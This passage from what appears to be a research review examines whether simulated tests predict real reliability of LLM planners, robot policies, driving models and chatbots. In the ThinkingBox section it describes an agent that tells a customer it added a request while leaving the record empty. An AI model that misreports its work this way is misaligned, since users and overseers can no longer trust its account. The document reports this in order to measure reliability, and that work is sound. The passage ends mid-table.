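In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that searches for a sequence of legal actions. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked several models for plans in three domains.

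| Test | Models | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Goebel and Zips | Nine, released from June 2024 to February 2025 | 63.4% at best (o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking) |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | 77.5% at best in advance, 40% step by step |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6, GLM-5 and others | GPT-5.2: 6% to 64% by domain; Claude 4.6: 56% to 98%; GLM-5: 23% to 82% |
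| Armony and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five others | 54%, 52% and 46% for the three named |

The last column doesn't show that planning got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the tasks and prompts differ. Goebel and Zips gave their models the formal PDDL files. Armony and colleagues averaged over four kinds of prompt. Across their eight models, 58% of plans were valid with a PDDL prompt and a worked example, but 16% were valid with a plain-language prompt and no example. The domain matters just as much. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, GLM-5 beat GPT-5.2 by 76 points on block stacking with disguised names, but lost to it by 19 points on package delivery. A hospital that chose a planner by its delivery score could easily pick one that does worse on the hospital's own tasks.

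### Generate and check

A planner that is right half the time can still be useful if an independent validator catches its mistakes. In a generate-and-check design, the language model proposes a plan, the validator checks it, and the system carries out only plans that pass. If a plan fails, the model gets the error report and tries again.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to stack blocks and a validator checked its plans. GPT-4's initial plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After it revised them in response to the validator's feedback, 88 were valid. The other 12 never became valid, but the validator would have stopped them all. The design therefore guarantees that no invalid plan gets through, but the system needs a fallback for those 12 cases, such as asking a person.

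Plans have to be checked by something independent of the model that wrote them. When GPT-4 itself judged the plans, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones and rejected one valid one. A second agent running on the same model is little better, since Pan and colleagues report that such agents tend to fail together. Two agents that each miss 10% of errors would both miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but agents that share a model might both miss nearly 10%.

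The guarantee covers only the written rules. Suppose that after the rejection, the bed planner adds the missing step, so that a cleaner prepares room 9 before Ben arrives. The validator accepts the five-step plan because the rules don't include cleaners or times. But in the opening example, no cleaner was free before 19:00 and Ben needed a bed by 18:00, so the room would not be ready in time.

In another design, the language model writes the formal description and a conventional program does the planning. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a small fine-tuned model paired with the planner Fast Downward produced successful plans in 78% of delivery tasks, 99% of air-travel tasks and 87% of the disguised block-stacking tasks, more than any model that planned directly. The description can still be inaccurate. In one of the paper's examples, it omits the link between two locations, so Fast Downward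 cannot find a route, and the system prompts the model to revise the description until a plan exists. This repairs an accidental omission, but it could also lead the model to invent a road, because the planner's error report shows only that a link would make the problem solvable. An error that leaves the problem solvable, such as omitting Ben's need for isolation, would produce no error report.

A check can also act later than the validator. Samani and Atkeson describe filters that alter an unsafe action as it happens, and monitors that hand control to a fallback system when a violation is near. A filter can prevent only the violations that its model of the world predicts, and a monitor must hand over control early enough for the fallback to work.

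Some requirements have no validator. If a coordinator asks for "the side room" and there are two, no rule determines which one they meant. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that scores the possible actions in such cases and asks the user whenever more than one passes a threshold. Its developers set the threshold using instructions whose right answers they know, so that the correct action passes with a chosen probability. That probability holds only if these instructions resemble those in real use, which leaves open whether sandbox results predict deployment.

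### Repeating the same task

A single run per task cannot show whether a planner will succeed on the same task tomorrow. Let *p* be the probability that a planner succeeds on a given task. The usual score, often written pass@1, is the average of *p* over all tasks. The chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed is

pass^*k* = average of *p*ᵏ

There is a similar-looking measure, pass@*k*, for the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds:

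pass@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Two planners can have the same 90% success rate but differ in how predictable they are. One might have a 90% chance of succeeding on each task, while the other always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Erratic planner | Predictable planner |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |

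A planner with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%. The more its failures are concentrated on particular tasks, the higher its pass^8.

Which planner is better depends on whether the hospital group can avoid or detect its failures. If the predictable planner fails only on children's wards, the group can exclude those wards from the operating domain and have a planner that works on the rest. The erratic planner is better if a validator can recognise every bad plan before anyone acts on it, because the group can then keep asking until it gets a good one. Without such a validator, staff cannot tell which tenth of its plans are bad.

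Pass^8 is the chance that a planner completes the same task eight times without a failure, not that it completes eight different tasks. Given eight different requests chosen at random, each planner completes all eight 43% of the time.

Raising a planner's observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^*k* on average, because chance variation in the number of successes pushes the result up. If a planner succeeds in 18 of 20 runs of one task, this method gives 43% for *k* = 8. The unbiased estimate is 35%, the share of all possible sets of eight runs from those 20 that contain no failure.

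### Consistency and three other dimensions

Repeatability is one part of reliability as Rabanser and colleagues define it. They took their definition from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divided it into four dimensions with twelve measures in all:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** is how much accuracy survives faults in the tools, changes in data formats and rewording of the request.
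- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks constraints, and how severe the consequences are when it does.

The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, reworded each request in five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also changed the format of the tools' data and, when each agent finished, asked how confident it was.

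Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Stated confidence matched success rates better in recent models, but on GAIA some of the newest were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

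Part of the lag may come from how the researchers measure consistency. Their score for a task is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if every run succeeds, 0 if half do, and 1 again if every run fails. The predictable planner in the example scores 1, and the erratic one about 0.64. If a weak model improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0 even though it has become more useful. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, and suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Small models may also score well because they fail the hard tasks every time.

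This doesn't explain away the sensitivity to wording or the poor separation of successes from failures, which are serious faults for the bed planner. Coordinators phrase requests differently, and a confidence score that fails to pick out the bad plans doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check. The evidence is narrow, though. The researchers used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and language models judged the safety violations.

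### Grading the records

ThinkingBox, a sandbox from Microsoft, repeats each task 20 times and grades the records the agent leaves behind. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but leaves the special-requests field empty. Someone grading only the conversation might pass the agent, and the customer would discover the omission at check-in.

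In a ThinkingBox task, the agent gets a fixed set of records, a list of tools and company policies, and talks to a simulated user who reveals details only when asked. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with the required result. The agent can reach that result by any route, but the run fails if a change to the records is missing, wrong or unrequested. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records, so earlier runs cannot affect it.

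*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, banking support and consulting support. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 65.4%. But Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on about 241 tasks (47.5%), while GPT-5.4 did so on only 128 (about 25%), according to Microsoft. GPT-5.4 still succeeded at least once on 91% of tasks, so its results were more erratic. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% and passed all 20 runs on 17.6% of tasks. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%.

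Like the repeated bed shortages, the extra runs add little breadth to the test. Claude Opus 5 completed 10,140 runs, but the standard error of its average is 1.91 percentage points, about what 610 independent runs would give.

Agents failed mostly because they did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. Li and colleagues put 80% of failures in this category on average, and 96% for Claude Opus 5. This seems to conflict with the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that agents handle broken tools well, probably because the two studies involved different kinds of error. An agent can often get past a timeout by trying again, but an unmet precondition requires a different plan. In generate-and-check designs, a validator's rejection also requires a different plan. The improvement from 40 to 88 valid plans in the block-stacking experiment may therefore be hard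 to repeat in a business with dozens of tools and several pages of policy.

The grading can be both too strict and too lenient. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) points out that an agent fails if it makes the right decision but records it with nonstandard values. ThinkingBox also scores only the outcome, so it can miss a mistake that the agent reverses before the end.

The simulated companies are also very small. The largest has 231 database rows and the smallest 72, so an agent searching for a customer has few similar names to confuse. All the records are synthetic, because the developers chose not to release real customer data. A planner can also learn the particulars of the sandbox. Li and colleagues used ThinkingBox's grades to train Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Kimi-K3, and its average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above both Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of that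 gain may come from handling business tasks better in general, and some from familiarity with these five companies. Separating the two would require a test on a real company's records.

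## Robots and vehicles tested both in simulation and in the world

Robotics researchers can often test the same system in a simulator and in the real place the simulator copies. For example, they film a kitchen counter, build a virtual copy, and test the robot on both. If the scores agree for the systems they have tried, they have some reason to trust the simulator's results for the next one.

### The paired design

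Most of these studies test policies, which are programs (now usually neural networks) that turn what a robot senses into its next movement. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and output arm movements.

In a paired study, researchers run the same policies on matching tasks in simulation and in reality, so each policy *i* has a real score *R*ᵢ and a simulated score *S*ᵢ. The Pearson correlation coefficient *r* measures how close these pairs come to lying on a rising straight line. With *R̄* and *S̄* as the average scores over all policies, it is

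*r* = Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √[ Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² · Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)² ]

The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the researchers find every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest gap in real scores among those pairs. They then average these gaps over all the policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

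Suppose a team tests three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Worst ranking mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 20 points (against B) |
| B | 60% | 60% | 20 points (against A) |
| C | 30% | 20% | None |

B scores highest in simulation, but in the world it succeeds 20 points less often than A. The correlation is still high, at about 0.80, mostly because C is far behind both in simulation and in the world. For A and B alone, the correlation would be −1. The mean maximum rank violation is the average of 20, 20 and 0, or about 13 points (0.13 on the scale researchers use).

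Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. If the simulator had given 40%, 30% and 15%, half the real rates, the correlation would be 1 and the rank violation 0, but policy A would fail 60% of the time in simulation and 20% in reality.

### Copying real scenes

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulator SIMPLER and the rank-violation measure. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit SIMPLER with first showing that simulation could evaluate policies made for real robot arms. To make the scene look real, SIMPLER copies the background from photographs, as in green-screen filming. This works only if the camera stays still, but most newer policies also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist.

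PolaRiS reconstructs the whole scene in three dimensions from a few minutes of video, so software can draw it from any angle while a physics engine handles contact between objects. A person can set up a new scene in less than 20 minutes. Jain and colleagues tested four VLAs in six paired scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular hand-built simulator, although some did well on the real robot and others did poorly.

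PolaRiS reached this agreement only after modifying the policies. When Jain and colleagues ran the robot with real physics but simulated images, they found that the images caused most of the disagreement. Slightly different lighting and missing shadows were enough to affect the policies, so this was an observation gap. To reduce it, they briefly trained each policy on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes. A few hundred training steps improved the agreement considerably, but too many made it worse.

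*PolaRiS* covers one simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three, using a common set of five VLAs and nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects the robot handled. One of the simulators, SIMPLER, has only three of these four conditions because it offered no test with unfamiliar objects.

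| Simulator | Average correlation | Average rank violation | Picked the real winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 conditions |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |

Results varied widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording changed, but when the scene's appearance changed, it ranked the best policy fourth and the worst second. The last column is also less impressive than it looks, because one policy, π0.5, won three of the four real comparisons. REALM and VLA-Arena ranked it first every time, so always guessing π0.5 would have done equally well.

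The researchers attribute REALM's lead to its realism, including realistic failures. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout, and only REALM reproduced that pattern. With only three simulators, this could be a coincidence. The evidence on fine-tuning is stronger because the researchers varied the amount within one simulator. With 10 demonstrations per task, REALM's average correlation rose from 0.785 to 0.878. With 20, REALM became worse than before at showing which changes hurt each policy, probably because the policies had memorised the simulated tasks and relied less on inputs such as the instruction.

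Fine-tuning weakens simulation results as evidence about a particular product, because the simulated score is for a retrained copy of the policy. The developer has to assume that the original would have behaved the same way.

### Simulators learned from video

A video model can replace both the reconstructed scene and the physics engine. It uses the latest camera images and the robot's next movement to generate the images that should follow, and the policy responds to those. Nobody has to build the scene, but objects in the generated images can change shape or disappear when the robot touches them.

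*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies this way. Each of the 4,186 generated runs began from a photograph taken at the start of a real trial in RoboArena, a large benchmark on physical robots. GPT-4o scored the progress in each video from 0 to 5, and the results had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's leaderboard. Agreement improved as the number of trials grew. Scoring each run only as a success or failure, with no partial credit, lowered the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.922, because a policy got no credit for picking up the right object if the video model then made it vanish.

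RoboWorld's figure of 0.989 comes from comparing one overall score per policy, and averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise in individual scenes. PolaRiS also reached 0.98 against RoboArena's overall scores, so the 0.989 does not mean that RoboWorld is more accurate than PolaRiS.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting photographs to look like spacecraft, mines and operating theatres, and again found a correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena. They suggest that developers could use such tests before sending robots to dangerous places. But the real-world scores came from the original, ordinary settings, not from dangerous places. The high correlation may only mean that the new backgrounds had little effect on the policies.

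In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) report strong agreement between results in a learned simulator and in the real world, on tasks that include rope and piles of small objects, which physics engines handle poorly. Their comparison includes policies from different stages of training. The half-trained ones widen the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get, as policy C does in the example.

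### When a validated simulator fails on other systems

SIMPLER worked for the policies of its time, but its average correlation was only 0.402 for the five newer policies in the 2026 comparison. The video simulator Ctrl-World had given promising results in narrow settings. In the more varied scenes that Jain and colleagues used, it often generated false images when the robot touched an object, and its rank violation was 0.22.

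PolaRiS did badly in a later test. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built a competing simulator that also reconstructs scenes from video. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, its results had an average correlation of 0.911 with real-world results. When they ran the same policies in PolaRiS, the correlation was more than 0.59 lower. However, they skipped the brief retraining that PolaRiS calls for, and its developers had already found that PolaRiS could not rank policies accurately without that step. The result is therefore a fair warning to anyone who wants to test an unmodified policy, but it does not refute the original study.

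A correlation between simulated and real results is specific to the simulator, policies, tasks and testing procedure used to measure it. SIMPLER's correlation did not carry over to policies with wrist cameras. Similarly, if the hospital group validated its sandbox on three bed planners, the result might not apply to a fourth that read scanned referral letters.

### Language models in charge of robots

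Most of the policies above decide how an arm should move to carry out one short instruction. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models in a role closer to that of an LLM-based planner, directing simulated arms, robot dogs and humanoids. Scores depended as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model. When models chose every arm movement themselves, they completed at most 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. They did far better when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement and the model could accept, change or replace it, but MolmoAct did better still on its own. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, the strongest models sometimes succeeded.

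For some tests, the researchers paused the simulator while the model generated its next command. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds. The results of the paused tests are an upper limit on what the models could do, since a real robot would have fallen over between commands.

Berman and colleagues also tried a real robot dog, a Unitree Go2, with a ready-made controller that handled the walking. In one task, the dog started about 25 feet from a table marked with a blue X, facing away from it, and had to get within a metre. The most common failure, as in simulation, was that the model stopped too soon. The researchers write that the real runs "generally aligned" with the simulated ones, but they do not say how many there were, so readers cannot calculate a correlation.

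In the office, the models also failed in ways that none of the eleven simulated navigation tasks was designed to test. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until somebody stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a crosshair drawn on its camera image to help it steer. It judged that a small trash can was safely to the left of the crosshair, then walked the robot into the can and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

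Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a drone test in which simulation correctly identified the weakest step. Andon Labs divided finding and following a person in an office into five simulated tasks: mapping the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. On every task except mapping, the best runs of Claude Fable 5, the strongest of 15 models, matched a baseline that people had built with coding agents. On a real drone, the model detected and followed the person better than the baseline did, but it could not fly between rooms and once flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

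Fable 5 had passed the simulated tests of location and navigation, but on the real drone, errors in its map led to errors in both. A hospital group that tested its bed planner's record-reading, bed selection and scheduling separately could miss this kind of problem, because each test would start from correct inputs.

Performance also varies between steps in real-world trials without a simulator. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes on four robot-dog programming tasks that had taken people assisted by an older Claude about three hours. But Opus 4.7's program could not make the dog nudge a beach ball back to the start, which requires constant small corrections.

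### Driving models moved to another car

Published driving models often score well on benchmarks made with one set of cameras. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted several of them to cars with different cameras in a new city. To find each fault, they changed one input while keeping the scene and the model fixed.

One model for detecting other vehicles scored 0.041 out of 1 on a five-camera car, even with the correct camera positions. The researchers fed it images with no recognisable content and found a pattern in its internal signals that varied by image row. The model had learned how distance relates to image row for cameras at the original height. When they shifted the rows of that pattern, the model's distance estimates changed.

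The detectors had been trained on images taken half a second apart, but the new cars supplied one every tenth of a second. One detector estimated the speed of parked cars at about 0.4 metres per second. This false motion disappeared when the researchers returned to half-second updates, and it reappeared when they changed only the time stamps. Correcting for image format, camera height and timing raised the first detector's score from 0.041 to 0.420 without retraining.

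A driving planner draws a path for the next few seconds, but the car follows only the first half-second before the planner draws another. Zhu and colleagues trained a planner on local driving and then rewarded it for paths that scored well as a whole. Its score on recorded scenes rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But in a simulation where its driving affected what happened next, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2% of events.

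To find out why, the researchers kept the camera images fixed and changed only the car's reported speed. The retrained planner began its paths 0.70 metres per second faster than the car was going, compared with 0.18 before the extra training. This barely affected the score, because the rest of the path could still be good. On the road, the car would speed up a little with every new plan. When the researchers rewarded the planner for how the car drove over repeated replanning, and for staying close to human speeds, success rose to 95.2%.

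These driving results come from a simulator that generates video, so they are not comparable with evidence from public roads such as Waymo's record. The test had 90 events of four seconds each, and the researchers chose half of them because the original planner had failed on those scenes in an earlier check. The number of successful events fell by about four, which could be chance, but the number with collisions rose from four to about eleven, which is less likely to be. On a public benchmark, the same kind of reward slightly improved success, from 88.3% to 89.6%, so the harm may be specific to the local data.

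Zhu and colleagues checked the simulator, a step that UN rules on driving simulators also address. A replay of the human driver's path completed all 90 events, and the planner made the same stop-or-go decision on 99% of frames whether it saw the original image or the generated one. But other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the planner did, so these checks cannot show how a driver would react to a car that pulled out too early.

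Fixing one component did not always improve the driving. Corrections to a detector from an open-source driving system roughly doubled its score, from 0.204 to 0.405, but the success rate of one learned planner that relied on the detector fell from 59.4% to 58.9%.

### From rankings to failure rates

Ranawaka and colleagues published success rates for three policies on the same 13 tasks in simulation and in reality, which is enough to calculate transfer factors:

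| Policy | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate | Transfer factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-specific π0.5, no SimFoundry training | 70% | 72% | 1.03 |
| General π0.5, trained in SimFoundry | 49% | 55% | 1.12 |
| Robot-specific π0.5, trained in SimFoundry | 39% | 54% | 1.38 |

The simulator ranked the policies correctly but exaggerated the best one's lead over the next, which was ten points in simulation and one point in reality. The two policies that had trained in the simulator did worse in reality than their simulated scores suggested, probably in part because they had learned features of the simulator. No single correction would fix all three predictions. For example, a team that measured the transfer factor on the policy that had not trained in the simulator and applied it to the last policy would predict a failure rate of 40%, when the real rate was 54%.

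In the comparison of REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER, the researchers replaced a simulated banana with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hotdog. This changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking.

Even the evidence about rankings is limited, because the studies tested few policies. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.9 among four policies has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1. *PolaRiS* is more convincing than a single such correlation because it used six scenes, but it tested the same four policies in all of them. *RoboWorld* tested eight policies, and the interval around its correlation of 0.989 runs from about 0.94 to 0.998.

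Rare failures are harder to measure. If a robot made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 runs, the 1,115 real runs behind the three-simulator comparison would have only about a 10% chance of including one. A paired study of that size could show the hospital group which of several bed planners makes the fewest ordinary mistakes, but not how often a planner would put an infectious patient in an open bay.

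## Simulated people compared with real people

Many planners deal with people as well as records and machines. A coordinator requesting a hospital bed may leave out half the details, misread the planner's question, or lose patience and phone the ward instead. Recruiting people for every test is slow and expensive, and no two groups behave exactly alike. Developers therefore often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, patient or colleague.

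τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, works this way. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a language model receives a customer's goal and constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and talks to the agent under test. The agent cannot see these instructions, so it has to ask for what it needs. As in ThinkingBox, a program grades the final records, but it also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer had asked for. The run succeeds only if both checks pass.

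The simulated customer is a separate component, so researchers can replace it with a person and leave the agent, tasks and scoring unchanged. Roboticists make the same kind of paired comparison between a real kitchen counter and its virtual copy.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a success rate as high as 77.8%.

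The transcripts suggest why. Simulated customers cooperated too readily. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulators also disclosed too much at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", leaving the agent to find out the rest, while a simulated one might open with a full name, email address, order number and date. When a conversation went badly, people complained and accused, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. This last comparison is the weakest because the researchers counted words and phrases across all turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

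Zhou and colleagues combine these differences in an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compare the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The researchers average such scores within four groups: communication style (*D*₁), information given (*D*₂), clarification (*D*₃) and reaction to errors (*D*₄). The index is then

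(*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + 100(1 − *E*) + *V*) / 6

*E* is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. *V* measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

*E* is much more useful than the index to a developer who wants to predict how often an agent will succeed. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on the index (73.5 to 71.2), but its *E* was 17.2 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. Different groups of people were 8.1 points apart, so GPT-4o came close to the best result this study could have detected. However, GPT-4o scored 31.5 for communication style, while people scored 87.4. Apparently, a simulated customer can sound quite unlike a real one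 and still make the agent's task about as difficult as a real customer would.

Correcting the obvious differences between simulated and real people can also make the prediction worse. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some behaviours moved closer to the human ones, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and *E* rose from 18 to 29 points.

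The participants also judged whether the agent had done what they wanted, and their verdicts were almost unrelated to the program's. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither verdict is fully reliable, because customers cannot see a wrong entry in the database, as with the hotel guest whose request for a quiet room never reached the booking, and later audits found faults in this version of τ-bench. The comparison between people and simulators is still useful because both faced the same tasks and the same scoring program, but the 63.6% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would satisfy an airline's customers.

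### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. On the retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company could therefore gain almost nine points on a rival's published score just by using a different model as the customer.

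The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They grouped tasks by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five, and chose three tasks from each group, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. The agent averaged 45.2% with American participants, which is fairly close because the errors in different groups partly cancelled out. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with 39.0% on those it had completed in three of five runs.

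Some of the surprising success on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a simulated score of 0% often understates the agent's true success rate in simulation. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after five failures would be one in seven, or 14%. Selection could therefore account for nearly half of the 30.8 points. The same calculation for three successes in five runs gives 57%, so selection explains little of the drop from 60% to 39.0% on the moderately difficult tasks. However, each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could change its average a lot.

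The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white American speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty did not account for the difference. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the AAVE group had only 22 members. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among younger adults, the gap was as large for Indian participants as for AAVE speakers, at 18.9 points, but differences in the agent's success between countries were small enough to be chance. A hospital group could therefore get a good average result from simulated coordinators even if the planner regularly misunderstood the staff of one ward.

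Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that the choice of simulator changes the score. Zhou and colleagues mostly saw inflated success rates, while Seshadri and colleagues saw rates that were too high on moderate tasks and too low on the hardest. The task samples could explain much of this difference. A sixth of Seshadri and colleagues' tasks had a simulated success rate of zero, which can only err by being too low, whereas Zhou and colleagues used every task. The agents and participants also differed. A developer could not have corrected all the scores in either study by subtracting a fixed number of points.

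### People asking a chatbot about symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and each of 1,298 participants in the UK received one or two of them. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

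| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

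In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never supplied the rest. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the whole scenario. Many participants also failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

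For the simulated version, Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and to consult the same chatbots. Its 300 conversations showed a little over half of the real drop in naming conditions, and no drop in choosing the level of care.

The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. With perfect prediction, a scenario that was ten points easier for simulated participants would also have been ten points easier for real ones, a slope of 1. Across the three models, the slopes ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 for the level of care and from −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions, where there was effectively no relationship. With only ten scenarios, the margins of error are wide, but all six exclude 1.

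One reason may be that the simulated patients were so alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. *The Average Patient* (2026) similarly reports that simulated psychiatric patients gave less varied answers than real respondents. Different prompts, published personas, larger models and extra reasoning did not remove the problem.

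Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the percentages are poor evidence about current chatbots. They are still good evidence about the test method, because the real and simulated participants consulted the same models about the same scenarios. A newer model might simulate patients better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully.

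The closest thing to a repeat is *SymptomAI*, a Google study by Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026). It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. The four versions that interviewed the user before giving a diagnosis were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. So a developer can recover some of the information that people leave out. But the study scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people decided to do, so it did not test the other loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment. It also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer a current model.

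### Turning simulated failure rates into real ones

The published figures are enough to calculate transfer factors, as for the robot policies:

| Comparison | Failures with simulated people | Failures with real people | Transfer factor |
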